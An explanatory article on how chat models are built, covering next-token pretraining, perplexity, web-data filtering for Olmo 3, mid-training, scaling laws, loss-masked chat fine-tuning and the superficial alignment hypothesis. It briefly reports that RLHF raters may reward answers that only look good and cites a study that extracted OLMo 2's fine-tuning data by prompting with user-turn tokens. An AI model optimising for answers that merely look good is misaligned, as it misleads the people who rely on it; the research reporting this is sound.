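# Pretraining on Internet Text, Chat Fine-Tuning, and Whether Imitation Limits a Model to Human Ability

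## How is a chat model made from internet text?

A chat model, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers written messages in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a neural network that takes in text and calculates what is likely to come next. The network is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers make a chat model in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the network learns to predict an enormous collection of text, most of it written by people and much of it copied from the web. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not yet act as an assistant. The developers then train the base model on example conversations until it answers questions instead of continuing them. This stage is called chat fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning or SFT.

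In both stages the network learns by copying examples. Some researchers therefore expect a model trained on human writing to level off at about human ability, since a copy can at best equal the original. Others disagree, and who is right depends a good deal on what the training rewards.

### Predicting the next token

Language models read and write in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens. Given some text, the network computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a network with a four-word vocabulary is given the phrase "So long and thanks for". It assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

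A program that can predict text can also write it. It picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Question answering is a special case. If the text asks who wrote *The Origin of Species* and ends with "A:", a good predictor should give a high probability to "Charles" and then, once "Charles" has been added, to "Darwin".

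Training needs no human labeling because the correct answer at each position is the token that comes next in the text. The training program takes a passage and has the network compute probabilities for the next token at every position. It converts the probability that the network gave to each actual next token into an error score. It then works out which direction to change each weight to lower the average error, and changes the weight slightly in that direction. The program repeats this procedure, called gradient descent, across the whole collection, which for the largest models contains trillions of tokens after developers have filtered the raw web pages.

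At every position in this loop, the network predicts from the real text so far, never from its own earlier predictions. Jurafsky and Martin call this teacher forcing. Pretraining therefore only trains the network to continue text that others wrote. When it later generates a long answer, it has to continue from its own words, including any mistakes in them.

Some tokens are hard to predict without knowing a relevant fact. Jurafsky and Martin's examples include the token that follows "The square root of 4 is" and the name of the author of *A Room of One's Own*. Learning to predict text can also teach a network biases. In their last example, a network that often sees "he" after "The professor said that" may come to associate professors with men.

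### Loss and perplexity

The error score is the cross-entropy loss. For one token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, and the loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a text of N tokens, the loss is the average:

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

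Here $x_i$ is the token at position *i* and $x_{<i}$ is everything before it. Perplexity is $e^L$, so researchers also call the loss $L$ log-perplexity. Lower values are better for both measures.

If a text has two tokens to predict, and the network gives the actual first token a probability of 0.5 and the actual second token 0.25, the losses are 0.69 and 1.39 nats (a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms). The mean loss is about 1.04 nats, and the perplexity is about 2.8. Loosely, the network was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens each time. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka warns against taking this interpretation literally, since real probabilities vary widely from one position to the next. It is exact at the two extremes, where a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1 and one that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary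 of 50,000 tokens has a perplexity of 50,000.

In base-2 logarithms, the same two losses are 1 bit and 2 bits. These are also the lengths of the shortest codes that could record the two tokens for someone with the same predictor. Better prediction therefore means shorter codes, which is why some researchers describe pretraining as compression. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that modern AI rests mainly on training a compressor, or equivalently a predictor, on a very large body of data, and that most other methods harness the intelligence this training produces.

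Perplexity measures how well a model fits a particular text, so comparing two models' scores means little unless both are tested on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way. Perplexity also doesn't measure truth. Suppose 70% of the pages that discuss some question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the right one. If nothing in the surrounding text separates the two groups, the model with the lowest possible perplexity gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.7. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (ICML 2026) proves that perplexity can be a misleading basis for choosing between models.

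In practice, though, loss follows general ability closely enough that the leading companies watch it. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can be used to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. OpenAI has published the loss of 13 of its base models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out text from its codebase. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025.

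### Temperature

The network gives each possible token a probability, and the program must then choose one. Always choosing the most likely token produces generic and often repetitive text. If the program instead draws tokens strictly in proportion to their probabilities, it fairly often picks an odd one that disrupts the sentence, because each odd token is improbable but there are so many of them.

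Most systems adjust the balance with a setting called temperature. Before it produces probabilities, the network produces a raw score for each token. The program divides every score by the temperature and only then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for their four-word example, where the raw scores are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5:

| Temperature | all | the | your | that |
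|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the network's own probabilities, so a well-trained model reproduces roughly the mix of continuations found in its training text. Near 0, it almost always gives the most common continuation, and at high temperatures it chooses nearly at random. Temperature can therefore change how closely the output imitates the training text, even though the weights stay the same.

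### The same question before and after chat fine-tuning

Asked "What is the capital of France?", the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3 may reply "(2 points)". CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives this example and explains that such a sentence was most likely to appear on an exam paper. Chat fine-tuning gives the model a different pattern to copy. Aalto University's *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* includes a sample training pair with the same question and the target output "The capital of France is Paris." After training on enough such pairs, on all sorts of subjects, a model responds to questions by answering them.

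The University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) compares the base and chat versions of one small model, Ministral-3-8B from the French company Mistral, on identical prompts. Given "List three causes of World War I.", the base version continued as if the prompt were a post on a homework-help forum. It produced user names, ID numbers, timestamps from November 2013 and a heading for the answers, but no cause of the war. The chat version used headings, bold type and numbered lists in its replies without being told to, because it had learned that format in its later training.

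An example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) suggests that base models already have the knowledge to answer questions. Lambert gave the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The continuation began correctly with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. The model had no tendency to stop after the correct answer because web pages seldom stop after one fact.

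### Imitation and reinforcement learning

Imitation learning means training a system to do what a demonstrator did in the same situation. In pretraining, the situation is the text so far, the demonstrator is whoever wrote it, and the system learns to copy the next token. Chat fine-tuning has the same structure and, as Jurafsky and Martin note, the same cross-entropy loss, but it uses different data. Aalto University puts a typical fine-tuning set at thousands to millions of examples, far smaller than a pretraining collection. The demonstrators are people who write example answers for fine-tuning or, in some cases, more advanced language models.

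The score in both stages is independent of the quality of the copied text. CSET concludes that supervised fine-tuning can teach a model only to "mimic—not exceed—human performance", and that a model will pick up whatever errors people frequently make. The loss function alone does not establish this limit, although it is a reasonable first guess. A language model copies many people at once, and at a low sampling temperature its performance need not match that of any one of them.

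Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model with scores instead of examples. The model produces outputs, something rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more likely. In the simplest version, the weights are adjusted in nearly the same way as in imitation, which raises the probability of a given text. The difference is that in RL the model wrote the text, and the score determines how far its probability should go up or down. Nobody needs to have written a good answer beforehand, as long as the model sometimes produces one and it gets a high score.

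The source of the score depends on the task. In the board game Go, the rules determine who won. For some problems in mathematics and programming, a computer can check the result, and training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No simple program can check whether a reply is helpful and polite, so for that developers use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict these choices, then use its predictions as the score for the chat model.

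RLHF still depends on people, but more on their judgment than on their writing. CSET compares the raters to someone who can tell a good dancer from a bad one without being able to dance. A model could therefore outperform its raters at the task, but the method works less well when raters can no longer tell which answer is better, because they may reward answers that only look good.

### From GPT-1 to current pipelines

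In 1948, Claude Shannon described how to sample text from a statistical model of language. The method behind chat models took shape in 2018, when several research groups showed that a network pretrained on general text could be adapted to particular tasks with little further training. One such network, OpenAI's GPT-1, used the transformer design that most language models still use. After pretraining, the researchers fine-tuned it separately for each task, and it beat strong specialized systems on several tests of language understanding.

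GPT-3, released in 2020, made much of that separate fine-tuning unnecessary. A user could put a few worked examples in the prompt, and the model would often continue the pattern without any change to its weights. But it still behaved like a base model, and getting useful answers out of it took skill. In 2022, OpenAI addressed this with InstructGPT, which it made by fine-tuning GPT-3 on written demonstrations of how to follow many kinds of instructions and then applying RLHF. ChatGPT, the model that made chatbots famous, was released that November and used much the same recipe, so its training also went beyond imitation. Lambert credits RLHF with making ChatGPT's success possible.

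Describing training as pretraining followed by chat fine-tuning is therefore a simplification, and it has become less accurate over time. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025), a study of how the stages interact based on more than 100 small models trained from scratch, divides the process into pretraining, continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Its continued pretraining is close to what many developers call mid-training, a late part of pretraining that uses a smaller and higher-quality mix of text. Lambert describes post-training, the umbrella term for everything after pretraining, as many stages that use three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning such as RLHF, and RLVR. Kaplan's outline has two stages, but the second is reinforcement learning, and chat fine-tuning does not appear. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its 2026 model, likewise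 credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment.

Researchers agree less on how much each stage contributes to a model's ability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, holds that pretraining gives a model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it. Pachocki has a similar view, that the later methods harness what the predictor has learned. If they are right, most of a model's ability comes from imitation, even after extensive reinforcement learning. Testing a finished chat model cannot show whether they are right, because every stage has contributed to its performance. To find out what imitation can do by itself, researchers have to study models trained by imitation alone, or compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning.

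## What does a model learn from web text, and how is the text chosen?

A base model imitates whatever text its developers give it, and they discard most of what they collect. Most companies disclose little about how they choose what to keep. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, publishes the complete training data and code for its Olmo models, so outsiders can follow the process. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe how they built the training set for two base models, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights. They started with 252.6 billion web documents and trained on 3.15 billion of them, about one in 80.

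### From a web crawl to clean text

The documents came from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly copies large parts of the web and lets anyone download the results. The Olmo developers used 104 of these snapshots, ending in December 2024. Each crawled page is an HTML file that contains menus, advertisements and formatting instructions along with the main text. An extraction program keeps only the main text.

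Simple rules then remove pages from known spam and adult sites, very short or very long documents, and documents full of symbols, repetition or stock spam phrases. A small language classifier keeps only English text. Together these filters cut the collection by 84.6%.

Two thirds of what remained were exact copies, partly because the crawler visits the same sites repeatedly. The pipeline finds them by computing a short fingerprint, or hash, of each document, since identical texts have identical hashes. It finds near-copies, such as an article that several sites publish under different headers, with MinHash, which estimates how many short word sequences two documents share. A last pass deletes repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, keeping at least one copy of each.

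| Step | Web documents left |
|---|---|
| Raw Common Crawl | 252.6 billion |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 billion |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 billion |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 billion |
| After removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion |
| In the final training mix | 3.15 billion |

The 9.7 billion documents hold about 8.1 trillion tokens. Removing copies saves computation and makes the model less likely to memorize passages word for word. Combining datasets can easily reintroduce copies. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) combined Olmo 3's web data with other public collections and deleted 11.6% of the tokens as duplicates. The overlap arose mostly because several of the collections came from Common Crawl.

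Other recent pipelines work in much the same way. *CuraWeb* (2026) reports that removing exact copies alone cut the number of documents from 184.9 billion to 41.4 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) lists similar steps for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, with filters that keep both English and Chinese.

### Scoring quality

To rank the surviving pages, Ettinger and colleagues trained a small classifier to tell good examples from ordinary web text. The good examples were answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" and three collections of chatbot instructions and conversations. A high score therefore means that a page resembles a clear explanation or an assistant's reply, whether or not it is true. Choosing pages by this score also moves the training text somewhat toward an assistant's style before chat fine-tuning begins.

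The developers sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, dropped the worst bands, and repeated the best ones up to seven times. In a separate test, they needed 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, and repeating the top 5% of pages several times worked better than taking the top quarter once.

### Mixing in papers and code

Web pages make up about three quarters of the final mix:

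| Source | Tokens available | Tokens in the mix | Share of the mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% |
| Web pages about math | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% |
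| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% |

The code appears about three times in the training data, and the math pages appear more than four times. The data doesn't include a separate collection of ordinary books, although some other developers use one. The PDFs had their own filters, including one to remove documents that contain personal information and that nobody meant to publish, such as bank statements.

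The developers found the proportions by experiment. They trained many tiny models of 30 million weights, each on 3 billion tokens with a different mix. They used the models' test results to fit a formula that predicts a model's score on each task from its mix, then searched for the mix with the best predicted average. That mix contained far more science, mathematics and software than the web does. In a trial with models of 1 billion weights, the new mix for web pages did worse than the natural one on only 13 of 54 tasks. The search produced a different mix when the developers counted tests of mathematics, code or question answering more heavily, so a base model's training text partly reflects what its developers wanted to measure.

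### Mid-training

After this first stage, Olmo 3 went through mid-training on 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many. The mix includes the best web pages and PDFs, but about 58% of it is synthetic, meaning that a program or a language model wrote or rewrote the text. There are new math problems with solutions, tidied-up Python code, and multiple-choice questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o mini made from Reddit threads. There are also long worked solutions from reasoning models. The effect on test scores was large:

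| | Math | Code | Multiple choice outside science |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model after pretraining | 23.5 | 19.8 | 71.9 |
| 7B model after mid-training | 59.8 | 31.9 | 78.2 |
| 32B model after pretraining | 48.4 | 29.8 | 80.6 |
| 32B model after mid-training | 69.7 | 39.7 | 85.7 |

Some of the gain in mathematics probably comes from training on very similar problems. One of the synthetic datasets contains 100 new variants of each of the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a benchmark that is part of the math score. The developers did search the mid-training data for the benchmark questions themselves and remove the matches.

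Data that improves one ability also leaves less room in the mix for data that improves another. When Ettinger and colleagues removed mathematics, code and worked reasoning, the math score fell from 57.3 to 27.5. Removing question answering and instructions instead raised the math score to 60.8, but lowered the score on multiple-choice questions outside science from 77.4 to 69.6. Worked reasoning and instructions involved less of a trade-off. Adding both to an earlier mix, with the total size unchanged, improved every group of tests and raised mathematics from 43.1 to 48.7. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that such data helps even earlier in training, with results rising by 28.4% in mathematics and 9% in code when it was included throughout a pretraining run of a trillion tokens.

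Mid-training makes it harder to tell how much a model can achieve by imitating people, because a finished base model like Olmo 3 has also imitated other language models, including some trained with reinforcement learning. The checkpoint from before mid-training is a better test, although web pages from 2023 and 2024 also include some chatbot output.

### How much does the choice of text matter?

In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of training text by giving every model of the same size the same architecture and training procedure. Comparing finished models cannot isolate this effect, because they also differ in size, design and training time. The researchers gathered a pool of 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, ran 416 experiments in which they chose the training text in different ways, and tested the models on up to 53 tasks.

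Filtering with a classifier made the largest difference. Models with 7 billion weights, trained on 280 billion tokens, scored between 35% and 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, depending on the filter. Guessing gets 25%, so the best filter nearly doubled the margin over chance compared with the worst. The best filter was a very simple classifier with well-chosen examples. People's judgments of quality were of little use for picking out good training pages. Using a dedicated program to extract the text, instead of the plain text that Common Crawl supplies, added at least 2.5 points to an average over 22 tasks.

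Li and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-weight model on 2.6 trillion tokens of their best data. It scored 64% on MMLU, against 66% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which had used 6.6 times as much computation. Recent gains look smaller. *FLUX* (2026) presents a new pipeline and tests it with 3-billion-weight models, which scored 32.14% on MMLU with its data, 31.98% with data from the DataComp-LM pipeline, and 29.88% with the FineWeb dataset. The 0.16-point lead over DataComp-LM is too small to mean much, but the new data needed only 39 billion tokens to match the overall score that DataComp-LM data reached with 60 billion.

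Better filtering clearly lets a model learn the same amount from less text. It is less clear whether filtering also raises the level a much larger model could eventually reach, since these experiments stop at 7 billion weights. Within that range, results from small models are a good guide to results from larger ones. Ten data recipes ranked in almost the same order at 3 billion weights as at 7 billion, with a correlation of 0.98.

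### Does code teach a model to reason?

Code typically makes up 10% to 30% of a general-purpose model's pretraining text, according to *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Developers include it so that the model can program, and because many believe it improves reasoning in general. The evidence that it improves reasoning is mixed.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models of 470 million weights on 200 billion tokens each, varying the share of code from 0% to 100%. Reasoning in ordinary language was best at 25% code, but only 3.4% better than with no code. Knowledge of facts fell as the share of code rose. Compared with the model trained on no code, it was 3.4% lower at 25% code, 31% lower at 75%, and 86% lower at 100%.

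In that design, more code also means less ordinary text, which could explain the lost knowledge. *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2025) therefore includes a second version that keeps 132 billion tokens of ordinary text and adds code on top. The models improved at arithmetic and at translating sentences into logical formulas. Their scores still fell on some tests of general knowledge and of word parts, so a shortage of ordinary text cannot be the whole explanation. The models were small, with 374 million weights.

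Zhao and colleagues, working with a corpus of 10 trillion tokens, defined code more narrowly. They counted only standalone programs with the comments removed, and put pages that mix code with explanation in a separate category. They then replaced the programs with more of all the other text, including the mixed pages. The model trained with the programs did 14.38% worse on mathematics than the one trained without them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies credited code with gains that came from the explanations around it. Their result contradicts that of Petty and colleagues less than it appears to, because the replacement text included more mathematics, while the ordinary text in the Petty study was general web pages.

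*The Magic Correlations* (2026) adds that the effect varies even among similar tests. Among models with 1 billion weights, those trained on a larger share of code scored lower on two tests of physical common sense and higher on one of social common sense. This evidence is weak because the experiment compared only three shares of code. Overall, training on code seems to improve programming and some formal skills but reduce factual knowledge. Text in which someone works through a problem probably helps reasoning most, and mid-training also supplies this kind of text.

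### Why prediction teaches facts, arithmetic and traits of writers

Storing facts helps a model predict many tokens, as long as those facts appear in the training text. A model trained only on computer programs has little chance to learn the date of a battle.

Memory is less useful for arithmetic. There are 81 million ways to multiply one four-digit number by another, and only a small fraction of them appear on the web. A network that has memorized some of the products will still fail on the rest. If it learns to carry out even part of the calculation, its loss decreases for every product, including those it has never seen.

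A model also predicts text better if it can work out from the first lines what sort of person is writing, what they know and what they are trying to do. "The results were" continues differently in a medical journal than on a football forum. Three spelling mistakes in a paragraph make a fourth more likely, and an amateur's chess notes contain weaker moves than a grandmaster's. The model therefore also learns to expect wrong answers from people who would give them.

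A network may still fail to learn a given skill, because the skill can have a tiny effect on the average loss. Suppose a page of 500 tokens contains the answer to one multiplication problem, written as a single token, and learning to multiply raises the probability of that token from 1 in 100 to nearly 1. This lowers the loss by 4.6 nats on that token, but by only 0.009 nats per token over the page. Networks generally learn frequent patterns first, and a small drop in the average loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

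### The scaling law

The loss falls in a regular way as developers use larger networks and more text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula:

$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

$L$ is the loss on new text of the same kind, $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ is the number of training tokens. $E$ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited text. The second term is the loss added by having a finite network, and the third is the loss added by having a finite amount of text. The constants $A$ and $B$ scale these terms, and the exponents $a$ and $b$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

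The fitted values were $E$ = 1.69, $A$ = 406.4, $B$ = 410.7, $a$ = 0.34 and $b$ = 0.28. For a model with 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94 nats per token. Doubling the text would cut the last term by 18%, and doubling the network would cut the middle one by 21%, so each further doubling lowers the total by less. The same research produced a rule of thumb that about 20 training tokens per weight gives the best result for a fixed amount of computation. Olmo 3's larger model was trained on about 170 tokens per weight, since a smaller network trained for longer takes less computation to run afterward.

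$E$ is the loss from the part of the text that no predictor can foresee. On fair coin flips, every predictor has an average loss of at least 0.69 nats per flip. Ordinary writing has the same kind of uncertainty in the name of the next customer or the choice between "big" and "large". The value of $E$ depends on the collection of text, so filtering changes it. It is also an extrapolation, and *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) refitted the same data and got 1.82.

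The formula has no term for human ability, so nothing in it makes the curve flatten once a model predicts text as well as a person does. But it describes only how well the model predicts human writing, including the mistakes in that writing.

### Lower loss and better test scores

Models with lower loss on text also tend to score higher on tests of useful abilities. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested 31 public models on 12 benchmarks in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*. They measured loss in bits per character of recent text, so that models with different tokens could be compared. The text was new web pages for knowledge, new GitHub code for programming, and new arXiv papers for mathematics. In each area, the average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as the number of bits fell, with a correlation of about −0.95.

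This evidence was strong for its time, but the models differed in size, data and design simultaneously, so we cannot conclude from it that lower loss alone produces the abilities. Developers can also raise a test score without improving prediction in general. Huang and colleagues mention a model that gained more than 10 points on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU after training on multiple-choice questions, while its score on an open-ended trivia test stayed the same.

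The link is looser when a model has to write out its answer, because it is continuing its own words instead of real text. Small models get nearly all generated answers in mathematics and programming wrong, so their scores are a poor guide to which training text is better. Ettinger and colleagues instead measure the loss on the correct answer, which falls steadily long before the model can produce that answer.

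Large models can fail at this too. On questions about a conversation, the base version of Google's Gemma 3 27B got 95.8% right when it could pick from a list, but scored 12.4 when it had to write the answer. Llama 3.1 70B scored 95.1% and 73.9. A gap like Gemma's probably reflects the form of the answers more than what the model knows. The Olmo developers saw an extreme case when they included chat data in mid-training with the special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The model began to write these tokens into its answers, the scoring program could no longer read the answers, and the score on grade-school math problems fell from 49 to 0. The developers then removed the tokens from the mid-training data and left them for chat fine-tuning.

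## What does chat fine-tuning change, and does it teach anything new?

Chat fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), which describes a later model in the same family as Olmo 3, reports that its 2.15 million chat examples contain 3.4 billion tokens, about 0.06% of the size of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. An addition this small is unlikely to supply much of what a chat model knows. Researchers disagree about whether fine-tuning teaches anything beyond a way of answering.

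### Who writes the examples

For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, producing a supervised training set of about 13,000 prompts. Writing good answers by hand is slow and expensive, so by 2023 many developers were training on replies from ChatGPT and similar models instead.

Dolci Instruct, the supervised set that Ettinger and colleagues built for Olmo 3's ordinary chat model, has 2,152,112 conversations, about 165 times as many as InstructGPT's. Real users wrote some of the prompts, including 302,406 from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Models wrote most of the replies. The developers replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 replies in older datasets with new ones from GPT-4.1. In 200,000 of the examples about using software tools, models wrote everything, including the user's requests and the tools' output. OpenAssistant, a project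 in which volunteers wrote both sides, supplies 7,132 conversations, or a third of one percent of the set.

| Subject | Conversations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and other checkable reasoning | 470,454 | 21.9% |
| General chat and precise instructions | 446,371 | 20.7% |
| Programming | 328,614 | 15.3% |
| Mathematics | 269,937 | 12.5% |
| Using tools | 227,579 | 10.6% |
| Safety | 110,295 | 5.1% |
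| Science | 103,825 | 4.8% |
| Languages other than English | 99,987 | 4.6% |
| Other | 95,050 | 4.4% |

A model trained on this set is therefore mostly copying other chat models. The choice of subjects also affects what the model does well. In trials on the earlier OLMo 2, adding math examples to a mix of 100,000 conversations raised the score on competition math from 6.6 to 14.2 but lowered the score for following precise instructions from 61.7 to 54.0.

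### From a conversation to a training example

A language model reads a single string of tokens, so developers use a chat template to turn a conversation between several speakers into such a string. The template is a fixed pattern that puts a special marker before each turn to show who is speaking. The speaker can be the user, the assistant, a tool whose results the model can read, or the "system", whose turn holds the developer's instructions at the start. Another marker shows where a turn ends. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) created a new token for this because the base model's end-of-text token might already have picked up other meanings in pretraining.

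Suppose that in one example the user asks how many legs a spider has, and the reply is "Eight." The template produces a marker that opens the user's turn, the question, an end-of-turn marker, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and then three more tokens: "Eight", the period and a final end-of-turn marker. The network computes a probability for each token as it did in pretraining, but the training program counts the loss only on those last three. This is called loss masking, and the formula is

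$$L = -\frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{i \in A}\log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

where $A$ is the set of positions that hold the assistant's tokens and $|A|$ is how many there are. With made-up probabilities, the calculation might look like this before training and after many such examples:

| Token | Probability before | Loss before | Probability after | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eight" | 0.10 | 2.30 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
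| Period | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| End-of-turn marker | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Mean | | 2.30 | | 0.13 |

More than half of the initial loss comes from the end-of-turn marker, because the base model has no habit of stopping after an answer.

The model still uses the masked question to predict the reply, but it isn't trained to predict the question itself. In a longer conversation, each assistant turn counts toward the loss, with everything before it as context. The recipe in *MIRA* (2026) masks system messages, user messages and tool results. Without the mask, training would also teach the model to write users' questions and to invent the results of its own searches.

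When someone uses the finished model, the chat program puts their message into the same template, adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and lets the model write until it produces an end-of-turn marker. The model can also write other parts of the template, such as the user's message. In *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025), researchers gave OLMo 2 only the tokens that open a user's turn and had it continue, to recover examples from its supervised set of 939,000.

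### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model acquires its knowledge and abilities almost entirely in pretraining, and later training teaches it which format to use with people. "Alignment" here means training a model to act as a helpful assistant. If the hypothesis is right, a small number of examples should be enough for this later training.

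To test it, they fine-tuned a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights on 1,000 examples, about 750,000 tokens. They took 750 examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, and 50 from an existing set of language tasks, and wrote the other 200. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the replies were in the style of a helpful assistant. They called the resulting model LIMA and used no reinforcement learning to train it.

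Crowd workers then compared LIMA's replies with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They judged LIMA's reply at least as good in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Claude, 58% with Google's Bard, and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model fine-tuned on 52,000 machine-written examples. It could hold coherent conversations of several turns although its training set had none, and adding 30 example dialogues to that set made them much better.

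These percentages include ties, so GPT-4 still won outright 57% of the time. Even so, the result is surprisingly good for 1,000 examples. The quality and variety of the examples mattered more than their number. A smaller model trained on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange answers wrote replies that scored half a point higher, on a six-point scale, than the same model's replies after training on 2,000 unfiltered answers. Zhou and colleagues also found that LIMA's perplexity on held-out replies, a measure of how well it predicted them, did not track the quality of its own replies, so they chose the final version by hand.

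### Prompting a base model instead

If fine-tuning only selects a format, a good prompt might have the same effect without changing any weights. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, first measured how much chat models differ from their base models. They had the chat version of Llama 2 7B answer 1,000 prompts, always taking its most likely token. At each position, they gave the base version the question and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the chat version's token. The base version ranked that token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. The remaining tokens were mostly stylistic or cautionary words, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", and were most common near the start of the reply.

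This comparison probably makes the two models look more alike than they are. At every position, the base model continues text that the chat model wrote, so it never has to write a good opening or recover from a bad one. The comparison also counts all tokens equally, although one incorrect digit can make an answer wrong.

The second experiment is more convincing because the base model has to write the whole reply. Lin and colleagues put a description of a helpful assistant and three example exchanges at the start of the prompt, 1,011 tokens in all. OpenAI models then graded the replies from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and safety:

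| Model | Base version, plain template | Base version, three examples | Official chat version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

For the two stronger base models, prompting with three examples worked slightly better than the developers' fine-tuning. The prompted models remained weak at mathematics and programming, and Lin and colleagues do not recommend the method for those tasks.

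Fine-tuning can also make a model's knowledge harder to access. When asked whether Facebook's parent company had changed its name, the prompted base version of Mistral 7B correctly gave the new name, while the official chat version answered that it had not. Lin and colleagues also cite earlier research in which fine-tuning a 13-billion-weight Llama on machine-written instructions cut its score on the MMLU exam from 42.5 to 30.3.

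If fine-tuning mostly selects a format, the model learns the style of the people who write its examples without being limited to their ability. A contractor who knows little chemistry can show a model how to lay out an explanation, and the model can then explain chemistry it learned in pretraining. In that case, CSET's view that supervised fine-tuning can only mimic human performance would be too simple.

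### Skills that improve with more examples

People comparing two chat replies may react mostly to style. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, therefore tested skills with answers that a program or an answer key can check. They fine-tuned Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on up to 10,000 examples of a single task, such as grade-school math or programming. Accuracy rose roughly as a power law,

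$$P \propto D^{1/b}$$

where $P$ is the accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. The models learned the required format from about 100 examples. Their errors in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling as the number grew, up to the full 7,500 math problems.

Raghavendra and colleagues also trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, with worked solutions. On new GSM8K problems, the LIMA copy got 14.7% right and the math copy got 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their answers to these problems, it preferred the LIMA copy's 84.4% of the time and the math copy's 0.24% of the time. LIMA's success in side-by-side comparisons is therefore weak evidence about any skill that a judge may fail to check.

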